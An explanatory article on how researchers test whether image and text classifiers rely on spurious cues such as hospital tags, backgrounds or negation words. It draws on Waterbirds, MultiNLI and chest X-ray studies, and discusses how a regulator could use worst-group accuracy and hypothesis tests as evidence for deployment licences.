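# Testing whether machine-learning models rely on spurious features, and using such tests as evidence for deployment licences

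## What a spurious feature is and what a licence would need to show

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "arthritis" or "no arthritis" to an X-ray. Its developers collect examples whose labels they know, and an algorithm adjusts the program until its answers fit. Because the developers do not write the rule themselves, it may rely on something they never had in mind. A spurious feature, or cue, is a property of the input that predicts the label in the available data but has no bearing on the task, so the link can fail in other data. A core feature is a property that the task is about, such as the worn joint in the X-ray or the bird in a photograph of a bird. Researchers have several ways of testing which kind of feature a model relies on, and a regulator deciding whether to allow a model onto the market could use the results as evidence.

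### A classifier that reads the tag

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-ray. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports real pneumonia classifiers that could identify which hospital had taken an X-ray.

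A model can have such a fault and still score well in testing. Suppose half the images come from hospital A, a specialist clinic where 90% of patients have arthritis, and half from hospital B, where 10% do. Each hospital prints its own tag on its images. A model that follows the rule "tag A means arthritis, tag B means healthy" is right 90% of the time without using any information about the knee. If the developer sets aside a random fifth of the images before training and tests the model on those, it scores 90% again, because the held-out images come from the same two hospitals in the same proportions. The rule fails at a third hospital with a different tag, because it covers only tags A and B. Moving the model to that hospital is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data on which a model was tested and the data on which it is used.

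The average also doesn't show where the errors fall. A group is the set of examples that share one combination of label and cue, so there are four groups here. The tag rule scores 100% on arthritis patients at A and healthy patients at B, and 0% on healthy patients at A and arthritis patients at B. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where it does worst, is therefore 0%. A developer who split the held-out images by tag and label would see the problem, but only someone who already suspected the tag would think to split them that way.

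Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other corners. At least three rules fit the original pictures (shape, number of white pixels, position), and no number of additional pictures with the same layout could distinguish between these rules. They use the term "shortcut learning" for the general pattern in which a model comes to rely on spurious features because they are enough to do well on its training data.

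The pattern has other names, and Delzer and Bender (2026) complain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the communities using them rarely cite one another. The name Clever Hans comes from a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to involuntary changes in its questioner's posture as the taps reached the right number.

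### Why training ends at the easier cue

Ordinary training is called empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Given n examples, it searches for the model f that minimises the average error (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures how far the model's answer for input xᵢ is from the label yᵢ. That sum doesn't depend on why an answer is right. When a cue and a core feature both reduce the error, which one a neural network uses depends mostly on which is simpler. In the experiments in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), every available feature predicted the label perfectly, and the networks relied only on the simplest one.

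Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn this into arithmetic. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule costs L bits to write down, plus D extra bits for every example it predicts less well than the best possible rule would. With N examples the total is L + N·D. A cue has a small L and a larger D, while a core feature is usually the other way round, so the core feature becomes the cheaper choice only once

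N > (L_core − L_cue) / (D_cue − D_core).

If the tag rule takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per image, and the joint rule takes 5,000 bits and wastes 0.1 bits per image, the switch happens at 12,250 images. If the cue predicts as well as the core feature in the training data, the denominator is zero and the switch never happens, which fits the result about equally predictive features.

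Marty and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits to which they had added a colour correlated with the label. Across their configurations, the dataset sizes at which real networks switched from one feature to another had a correlation of 0.976 with the sizes the theory predicted. The theory assumes that each candidate rule uses only one kind of feature, whereas the networks blended features near the switch. Still, it explains why adding data does not reliably stop a model from relying on spurious features. In a second set-up, the digits carried watermarks that were hard to learn but very predictive. The networks relied on digit shape at moderate dataset sizes, then switched to the watermarks as the data grew.

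### Equal scores, different models

Models trained in the same way on the same data often have different defects, so the data are not the only source of the fault. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with 50 copies of a standard image classifier, all trained on the same photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices made during training. On ordinary held-out photographs, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs gave almost no indication of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

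Pixelation is not a spurious cue, so that result is only indirect evidence about reliance on such cues. Their experiment with language models is more direct. They produced 100 versions of a model that rates how similar two sentences are, again changing only the seeds. All 100 versions scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the standard test. To measure reliance on gender, they checked whether each version rated a sentence about a doctor, for example, as closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. They then compared the answers for many professions with the share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 in some versions to 0.7 in others, so models trained with the same method on the same data relied on gender to quite different degrees.

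D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equal held-out performance, and they use stress tests to tell such models apart. A stress test may score each group separately, use data from a different source (such as a new type of camera), or compare an input with an altered copy of itself. The altered copy is a counterfactual edit if it changes only one property, for instance by swapping tag A for tag B on the same knee.

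### Encoding, dependence and harm

Once someone has found a cue, people tend to confuse three claims: that the model encodes the cue, that its predictions depend on the cue, and that this dependence does harm. *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2018) provides evidence on each.

A model encodes a cue if one can recover the cue from the model's internal representation of the input. Badgeley and colleagues used a neural network to turn hip X-rays into lists of numbers, and trained simple classifiers on those numbers to predict 20 things, including fracture, the patient's sex and the scanner. All 20 classifiers did better than chance. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 1.00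 for the scanner and 0.78 for fracture. The numbers therefore held complete information about the scanner, but this result doesn't show whether the fracture classifier used it.

The test for dependence used a series of test sets in which patients with and without fractures resembled each other more and more closely. The classifier's AUC was 0.77 with no matching and 0.76 with age and sex matched. It fell to 0.67 when all the patient variables were matched, including pain and recent falls, and to 0.52, statistically no better than chance, when hospital variables such as the scanner were matched as well. Nearly all of the classifier's apparent skill had come from who the patients were and how the hospital had handled them. Matching does not lower every model's score. A fracture detector from another research group scored 0.99 before and after matching, although its dataset recorded fewer variables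 to match on.

A network can encode a signal without depending on it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites work on synthetic brain scans in which the network encoded some signals that it did not use for its main task.

Harm depends on what people do with the output. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor with a formula that combined the classifier's output with the patient's other details as if the two were independent evidence. The details alone gave an AUC of 0.79, and adding the classifier raised it to 0.84, so the flawed classifier still helped somewhat. A single model with access to both reached 0.86. The formula plausibly did slightly worse because it counted the same facts twice. These results apply to data from the hospitals where the classifier learned its associations. In a hospital that sends its patients to different scanners,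 relying on those associations could produce confident mistakes.

### Whether a cue is spurious depends on the task

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal. Machine-learning researchers seldom use the word that way, according to Bell and Wang (2024). *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* reviews 287 papers and groups their reasons for objecting to a correlation. The reason was that the correlation would not hold on new data in 44% of papers, that it was irrelevant to the task in 36%, that it was socially harmful in 28%, and that it departed from how humans do the task in 18%. Only 4% appealed to causation. The percentages overlap because some papers gave several reasons.

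These reasons all lead to the same verdict on a printed tag, but they can lead to different verdicts on age and sex. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022) notes that a sensitive attribute may have a strong and biologically plausible link to the disease. In the hip data, patients in the age-matched test set averaged 75 years, against 61 in the full test set, because people with fractures tended to be old. Age is a legitimate predictor if the task is to estimate a patient's risk of fracture. But a score that mostly reflects age is nearly useless to a doctor who already knows the patient's age and needs to know what the image shows. Analysing the images cannot settle which task is the right one. Adebayo and colleagues leave the judgement to experts in the field, and in an approval process somebody has to write it down before the test begins.

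### What a licence decision needs

A licence here means permission, based on evidence, to deploy a model. Deciding whether to grant one first takes a requirement that the model must meet. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) usually express this requirement as a measure that must exceed a threshold. The measure should depend on the claim at issue. A ban on encoding the hospital would exclude models that encode this information but never use it, whereas a minimum worst-group accuracy directly limits errors in the group where the model performs worst.

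The regulator also needs a test, because the requirement concerns how the model behaves in general and any check covers only a finite sample. A hypothesis test rejects a default assumption, the null hypothesis, only when the data would be surprising if it were true. Singh and colleagues' null hypothesis is that the model fails the requirement, so the burden of proof falls on the provider, the company that submits the model.

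A licence might require a model to detect arthritis in more than 80% of the arthritis patients at hospital B, the group where the tag rule scored zero. The regulator tests the model on 200 such patients and sets the pass mark at 170 correct. A model whose true rate is exactly 80% would reach the mark about 4% of the time, and a worse model less often. That 4% is the wrongful approval rate (α), the chance that a model which fails the requirement passes the test. Power is the chance that a model which meets the requirement passes. It is about 99% for a model with a true rate of 90%, but only about 55% for one at 85%, which also meets the requirement.

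Small samples make this worse. With 50 patients and a pass mark of 45, α stays just under 5%, but the 90% model now passes only 62% of the time. A regulator should expect small samples, because a cue that predicts well is one that few examples contradict. Reversing the null hypothesis would shift the burden of limited evidence from the provider to the public. If the regulator assumed compliance and needed equally strong evidence to *reject* a model, one with a true rate of 70% would pass 57% of the time with 50 patients, compared with less than 0.1% under the original rule.

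These figures all refer to patients like those in the sample, so the decision has to specify the population it covers in terms of patients, hospitals and scanners. Bell and Wang found that researchers who want correlations to generalise rarely say what they should generalise to. Specifying "all conditions" would not work, because every correlation fails in some possible population.

Finally, a licence needs a rule for changes after approval. A hospital may buy a new scanner or start to see different patients, and the provider may want to retrain the model on newer images. Even routine retraining can change which features a model relies on. D'Amour and colleagues trained language models that differed only in their random seed, and the models differed in how much they relied on gender. A regulator therefore has to decide in advance which changes the original evidence still covers and which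 require a new test.

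## Waterbirds: comparing accuracy where the background agrees and disagrees with the label

When a developer or regulator already suspects that a model relies on a particular cue, the simplest test is to collect examples in which the cue points to the wrong label and count how many the model gets right. The standard case is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds in woodland, so a classifier can do well by using the scenery, and the dataset was built to measure how much classifiers do so. Researchers still use it, and Singh and colleagues used it in an experiment for their 2026 licensing proposal.

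### Birds pasted onto new backgrounds

Sagawa and colleagues started from an existing collection of bird photographs that came with each bird's species and exact outline. They labelled seabirds, such as albatrosses and puffins, and waterfowl, such as mallards, as waterbirds, and all other birds as landbirds. They cut each bird out along its outline and pasted it onto a photograph of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest).

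In the training set, 95% of waterbirds went onto water and 95% of landbirds onto land. In the test set they split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. They did the same in the validation set, which developers use to choose between versions of a model. *ExMap* (2024) lists the resulting counts:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
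| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

A rule based only on the background, with "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land, is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. On the test images, it is right on 2,255 + 642 = 2,897 of 5,794, or exactly 50%.

Even with a balanced test set, average accuracy can hide a model's reliance on the background. Sagawa and colleagues average the accuracies of the four groups, weighting each group by its share of the *training* set. The background rule still scores 95% on that measure. Waterbirds on land have a weight of only 1.2%, so a model that misclassified 40% of them would lose less than half a percentage point. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, weight every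 test image equally instead, so "average accuracy" on Waterbirds can mean different things in different papers.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group, min_g Acc_g, where Acc_g is the share of correct answers in group g. It does not require choosing weights for the groups. The background rule scores 0%, because it is wrong about every waterbird on land and every landbird on water.

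Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on other photographs, in the ordinary way. After 300 passes through the training set, the network classified every training image correctly. On the test set, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. When they stopped after one pass, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, which is close to what the background rule would score. This result fits the evidence that networks tend to rely on the simpler of two useful features.

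### Training for the worst group

Their remedy was Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation. Instead of the average error, it makes the largest group error as small as possible:

min over models f of max over groups g of E_g[ℓ(f(x), y)],

where E_g is the average over group g and ℓ measures error as before. The developer has to know the group of every training image, but the finished model does not need that information. The algorithm works as follows:

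1. Give each of the four groups a weight of 0.25.
2. Pick a group at random, draw an example from it and compute the model's error ℓ.
3. Multiply that group's weight by exp(ηℓ), where η is a small constant, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model to reduce its error on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight. Then go back to step 2.

If η is 0.1 and the error is 2, the group's weight rises from 0.25 to 0.289 and the other three fall to 0.237 each. Over thousands of steps, a group whose error stays high ends up with most of the weight.

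Group DRO was not enough by itself, because a large network can fit every training image. Once the training error is near zero in all groups, no group has a noticeably higher error for the method to prioritise. A network fully trained with Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% on Waterbirds. On CelebA, it reached 41.1%, no better than ordinary training. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair and the cue is the person's sex.

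Group DRO did much better when Sagawa and colleagues kept the network from fitting the training set perfectly, either by stopping early or by penalising large parameter values. With a strong penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.6% for Group DRO and 21.3% for ordinary training. With ordinary training, a network that cannot fit every example loses accuracy in the smallest groups. Sagawa and colleagues also added a term C/√n_g to each group's error, where n_g is the group's size and C a constant, because networks overfit small groups more. The term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding it raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

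After a wider search over settings, worst-group accuracy in the 2019 results was 63.7% for ordinary training and 91.4% for Group DRO, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. Showing the network every group equally often gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0%, so rebalancing alone produced most of the gain on this dataset.

### Where later methods stand

Later papers report different scores for the same method. Group DRO has a worst-group accuracy of 86.0% in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) and 82.2% in the experiments of Roder and Schweighofer, where ordinary training reaches 74.9%. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) obtained 65.4% with a version that needs less computation because it trains only the network's last layer. Part of the variation probably comes from how the researchers chose the final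 model. Sagawa and colleagues kept the version with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, while Roder and Schweighofer used ordinary validation accuracy to avoid using information about the backgrounds in the choice.

A regulator therefore learns little from hearing that a provider used Group DRO. The submitted model needs its own test.

Methods that use group labels still generally do best. *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026) reports 83.0% for a network trained without group labels, below the dedicated methods in the same comparison. One of the strongest methods is deep feature reweighting (DFR), which trains a network normally and then refits its last layer on data with equal numbers from each group. DFR scored 90.7% in Roder and Schweighofer's tests. Their method, AutoBackSwap, beat it by more than two points without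 group labels. They marked the birds by hand in 287 images, trained a small network to find the birds in the rest, and pasted birds onto each other's backgrounds to make new training images.

They also removed the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land from the training set, so that the background predicted the label perfectly. Ordinary training then fell to 33.4%, Group DRO to 27.6% and DFR to 15.1%, while AutoBackSwap stayed at about 92%. Group DRO and DFR both depend on having a few images in which the background disagrees with the label. A developer whose data contain no such images has nothing to rebalance and cannot discover the fault using its own images.

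### Sampling error in small groups

All these scores are estimates from a limited number of images. If a model's true accuracy in a group is p and the group has n images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of p. At 80% accuracy, that range is ±3.1 percentage points for the 642 waterbirds on land in the test set and ±6.8 points for the 133 in the validation set.

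If the test set had kept the training mixture, it would have contained about 68 waterbirds on land, and the confidence interval would have been ±9.5 points. Sagawa and colleagues could avoid this because they made the images themselves. In their other datasets, they could not choose the size of the rare groups. An interval of ±1 point would require about 6,100 waterbirds on land, more than the whole Waterbirds test set. A two-point lead, such as AutoBackSwap's over DFR, is within the sampling error for 642 images, although testing both methods on the same images removes some of that error.

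Groups in real data can be far smaller. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes a diabetes dataset with 5,000 patients for evaluation. Of these, 2,689 are women, 620 are women over 80, and 6 are Hispanic women over 80. With six patients, one more mistake lowers the measured accuracy by about 17 percentage points.

The measured accuracy of any one group is about as likely to be too high as too low, but taking the minimum tends to select a group that scored below its true accuracy by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of four groups, with 133 examples per group. The lowest of the four measured accuracies will average about 76.4%. With 64 groups of that size, the lowest will average about 72%, even though the true accuracy is still 80% in every group.

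Octadion and colleagues measured an effect of this kind with prediction sets, which are lists of possible labels that should include the right one 90% of the time. After they set a separate threshold for each group, the sets included the right label 90.2% of the time on average over the four groups. The lowest group was between 1.8 and 4.5 points below that average, which is about what chance alone would produce. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) points out that sampling noise also makes gaps between groups look larger than they are, especially when some groups are tiny.

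For a licence, this bias works against the provider. Suppose a regulator requires every group to pass its own test, each with a wrongful approval rate of 4%. A non-compliant model has at least one group that falls short, and that group has to pass, so the regulator approves the model at most 4% of the time. But the requirement also lowers the test's power, its chance of approving a compliant model. In the earlier example with 200 patients and a pass mark of 170, a model with a true rate of 85% passed about 55% of the time. If it had to pass in four such groups, it would succeed only about 9% of the time.

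Selection by the provider biases the estimate in the opposite direction, upward. If a provider trains 20 copies of a model that all have a true accuracy of 80% in some group, and keeps the copy that does best on 133 examples from that group, that copy will score about 86.5% on average on those examples. The regulator therefore needs to test the model on images that the provider didn't use to choose it.

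Statisticians can also improve accuracy estimates for small groups by borrowing information from larger ones. *SureMap* (2024) notes that plain group averages are unbiased but perform poorly for groups with few examples, whereas an estimator with some bias can be closer to the truth because it varies less. The subgroup regression method gives usable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 examples. This is useful for routine monitoring but risky for detecting a spurious cue, because such estimators work well when groups resemble each other, and a model that relies on the background may do very well with waterbirds on water and very badly with waterbirds on land.

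### Cues in text

In text, a cue may be a single word. In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in the MultiNLI dataset, and those that contradict the premise contain words such as "never" and "no" unusually often. A model can therefore guess "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains one.

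*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) describes a procedure that tests for reliance on cues of this kind. A language model proposes surface patterns and writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any sentence pair, so nobody has to label the examples by hand. From 625 candidates for MultiNLI, Ravuru and Srivastava kept 10 that were clearly associated with one of the three answers. A trained classifier does not necessarily use a pattern that is associated with an answer in the dataset, so the procedure then tests the classifier.

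It begins with a screen that resembles the Waterbirds comparison. For each cue, it takes the examples where the cue is present but suggests the wrong label, and checks whether the classifier gives that label more often on these examples than on those without the cue.

Suppose a tester has 120 sentence pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, and the classifier calls 36 of them contradictions (30%). It makes the same mistake on 60 of 400 pairs that have no negation word and are not contradictions either (15%). The overall rate is 96/520, or 18.5%. If the cue made no difference, the standard error of the gap between the two rates would be

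√(0.185 × 0.815 × (1/120 + 1/400)) ≈ 0.040,

so z = 0.15/0.040, or about 3.7. Chance would produce a z that large about once in 10,000 tries. Ravuru and Srivastava require a probability below 0.01, which corresponds to a z of about 2.3.

The difference could still arise because sentences with negation are harder for other reasons, so the procedure adds a counterfactual edit. The language model GPT-4o rewrites a pair with as few changes as possible, removing the cue while keeping the right answer the same. The line of code confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model labels the new pair without being told the intended answer. Ravuru and Srivastava count a cue as used if the classifier's probability for the answer the cue suggests drops by more than 3 points on average and the drop is statistically significant. A full run on MultiNLI cost about $10 in language-model fees.

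They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models from before 2020. All 10 cues passed the screen on both models, but the rewriting confirmed only 9 on BERT and 6 on RoBERTa. The largest effect came from words shared between the premise and hypothesis, a cue that the hypothesis follows. Removing the overlap lowered the probability of that answer by 15.0 points. Removing negation words lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.9 points. Three other cues for contradiction affected BERT but not RoBERTa, although both models were trained on the same data.

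The cue with the strongest association in the dataset, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, failed the rewriting test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that the models don't use the cue, but the evidence is weak. Only 27 rewritten pairs were available, and the average drop was 7.4 points, nearly the same as for negation words, which had 421 pairs. They calculate that the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. A regulator who puts the burden of proof on the provider could not accept this result as showing that the models don't use the cue.

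A human reviewer checked 100 accepted rewrites and found that 94 kept the right answer. Five of the six failures were among the 50 rewrites from MultiNLI, typically because the new wording had softened the original, for instance from "never" to "rarely". The reviewer considered these five borderline. But if a classifier correctly became much less confident on a tenth of the pairs, that alone could lower its average by several points, as much as some of the confirmed effects. When several cues occur together, the edits also remove them together, so the drop for any one cue is an upper bound on its own contribution.

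Ravuru and Srivastava ran the procedure on film reviews as a check. Words such as "terrible" and "superb" are core features that predict whether a review is positive, and the rewriting test confirmed none of the 13 cues they could test. They conclude that the test works as a gate. Their results on toxic online comments make this conclusion less convincing. The test confirmed all 10 cues there, including mentions of race and religion, but the largest drop, about 66 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are surely part of what makes a comment toxic, so the test confirmed a core feature.

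### Low scores with other causes

Comparing groups works only if someone has named the cue and can tell which examples contain it. In Waterbirds the backgrounds are already known, because Sagawa and colleagues chose them. For other datasets, someone has to annotate the images or write a program to detect the cue. UNMASK uses programs, so it cannot find cues that a line of code cannot express, such as a writer's style. Researchers have also developed ways to discover groups automatically. An approximate label can still be useful in training. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the person's sex in CelebA with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9%. It reached 86.7% with the right attribute, and ordinary training reached 37.8%.

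A low score in one group also doesn't prove that the cue caused the errors, because the group may be hard for other reasons. Roder and Schweighofer tested some general-purpose models that had no training on Waterbirds. CLIP, which matches images to written descriptions, scored 31.5% in its worst group. It was right on only 60.0% of all the test images, so it was poor at the task in general, and its low worst-group score doesn't show that the background caused its errors. Qwen3-VL, a 2025 model that they had instructed to ignore the background, scored 70.6% in its worst group. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), a different version of CLIP scored 75.3% on average and 47.2% in the worst group.

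Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, propose a way to separate the two causes. They train one model in the ordinary way and another with extra weight on the small groups, which discourages it from using the cue. They then compare how well the two models predict the correct labels in the worst group:

K = log [P(labels | reweighted model) / P(labels | ordinary model)].

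A high K means that the group becomes easier once the model stops using the cue, and a K near zero means that the difficulty has other causes. K is 1.32 for Waterbirds and 2.39 for CelebA, but −0.15 for MultiNLI. The MultiNLI result is consistent with the UNMASK results, because BERT can depend on negation words to some extent while most of its errors in the worst group have other causes. That group also has only 87 examples in Ravuru and Srivastava's test data, so BERT's score of 62% on it has an interval of about ±10 points.

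K depends on the remedy as well as the cue, so a failed remedy would produce a low K even if the cue mattered. In the 2019 experiments, extra weight on small groups failed on MultiNLI, where worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training. Bell and colleagues repeated the calculation with Group DRO and report almost identical results, which makes a failed remedy a less likely explanation for a low K. They also found that a method that works on one dataset may not work on another. DFR was the best of 22 methods on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, another image dataset, where K is −0.47.

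Waterbirds allows a more direct check by comparing accuracy on waterbirds shown on land with accuracy on waterbirds shown on water. The birds come from the same collection, so they should be similarly difficult to classify, and a large gap suggests that the model relies on the background. Some birds may be harder to make out against a forest, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points. With 642 images on each side and accuracies near 80%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about ±4.4 points. The comparison is harder to interpret in natural photographs, because pictures of blond men and blond women may differ in lighting, age or hairstyle as well as sex.

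Even a good score for a group is an average over the examples in that group. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, note that Group DRO assumes the training examples from a small group represent that group well, which 56 birds may not do. They split standard datasets so that the make-up of the minority groups differed between training and testing, and existing robust methods did much worse. For example, a model could pass a test on waterbirds on land when most of them are ducks but fail when most are gulls.

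## Chest X-ray classifiers: other hospitals, masked images and edited images

The Waterbirds test works because Sagawa and colleagues could paste any bird onto any background. Researchers studying chest X-ray classifiers can't combine diseases and cues at will in real patients, and they often don't know which cue to look for. They can test the classifier at another hospital, hide part of each image, or change one thing in an image and see whether the prediction changes. Each method locates the cue more precisely than the one before it, but depends more on altering the images correctly.

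### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a standard image network, DenseNet-121, on chest X-rays from American hospitals. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center provided 112,120 images, Mount Sinai Hospital 42,396 and Indiana University's patient network 3,807. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the images showed it, than at NIH (1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%). They trained one model on images from NIH, one on images from Mount Sinai and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. The models' AUCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, were:

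| Trained on | New images from the same source | The other large hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

Most of the pooled model's large apparent improvement came from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients, which raises the score only when the test mixes images from both hospitals. The pooled model scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, about the same as the models trained at a single hospital.

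A rule that predicts pneumonia from the hospital alone has an AUC of 0.861 on the mixed test set. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in that set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. For a rule that gives only two scores, the AUC is the average of those two shares. Zech and colleagues added this comparison after outside review. The calculation takes very little work, and a regulator could reasonably demand it from any provider that pools data from several sites.

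Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital a chest X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. The metal marker that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right was a strong clue, but removing it would not have hidden the source. The network divided each image into 49 regions, and in a sample of NIH images, it predicted NIH with at least 95% certainty from each of about 36 regions on average.

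Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network correctly classified all 6,254 test images as coming from either the emergency department or the wards. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with the colours inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

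### Why a drop in accuracy does not identify the cue

The pooled model's fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana fits the idea that it relied on identifying the hospital, but the hospitals also differed in their patients and labels. All the Indiana patients were outpatients, while many at Mount Sinai were too ill to travel to the radiology department. Mount Sinai images were labelled positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two hospitals. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 score runs from 0.745 to 0.885. With so few cases, the study could easily have missed real drops in the two single-hospital models, whose Indiana scores did not differ significantly from those at their own hospitals.

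Differences in labelling can even make a model look better on images from other hospitals. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO’s standardized methodology* reports AUCs 5–11% higher on outside images. The outside set contained more images on which human readers agreed, which were easier to classify.

The size of the drop is also a poor way to compare models. The pooled model had both the largest drop and the highest score on the Indiana images, although the intervals overlap. A large drop means that the original test overstated the model's performance, but the score in Indiana matters more for a decision about Indiana.

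To test whether the model was using the hospital as a cue, Zech and colleagues built five new training sets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the division of those cases between the hospitals varied. With equal rates at both, the model scored 0.739 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals' images but only 0.641 on Indiana's. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 and 0.683. Strengthening the link between hospital and disease therefore raised the model's score at the training hospitals and lowered it in Indiana.

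Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025), in *SpurBreast*, used a similar design with breast MRI scans. They took all the images with tumours from scanners with one magnetic field strength and all those without from scanners with another. People can't tell the two kinds of scan apart by eye. Networks trained on these images reached 99% accuracy on validation images with the same pattern, but only 52–55% on test images without it. When the researchers instead linked the label to the type of surgery a patient would have, test accuracy was 74–77%, compared with 77–79% for networks trained on a similar number of images with no planted cue. A model therefore won't necessarily rely on a feature that is perfectly associated with the label in its training data.

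In both studies, the researchers could isolate the cue because they controlled the training data. Regulators usually can't retrain a finished model on a different mix of patients, so they need a test that works without retraining.

### Cues that survive the move to another hospital

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups published X-ray classifiers that seemed to detect the disease very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a classifier of this kind from similar data. The 408 positive images came from an online collection of figures from scientific publications and other web sources, and the 112,120 negative images came from the NIH. Any feature that distinguished the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2021.

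The classifier lost half of its predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues also trained a model on the Spanish images, expecting fewer spurious cues because the positive and negative images came from the same region. That model did well on new Spanish images but poorly on the original collection. The Spanish negatives all came from one hospital and the positives from several, in different years, so the model could still use those differences to tell positives from negatives.

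DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks had the same problem, so network size wasn't responsible. The task might also have changed, because images in scientific publications tend to show visible disease, whereas a Spanish patient with clear lungs could count as positive because of a laboratory test. They therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the drop remained.

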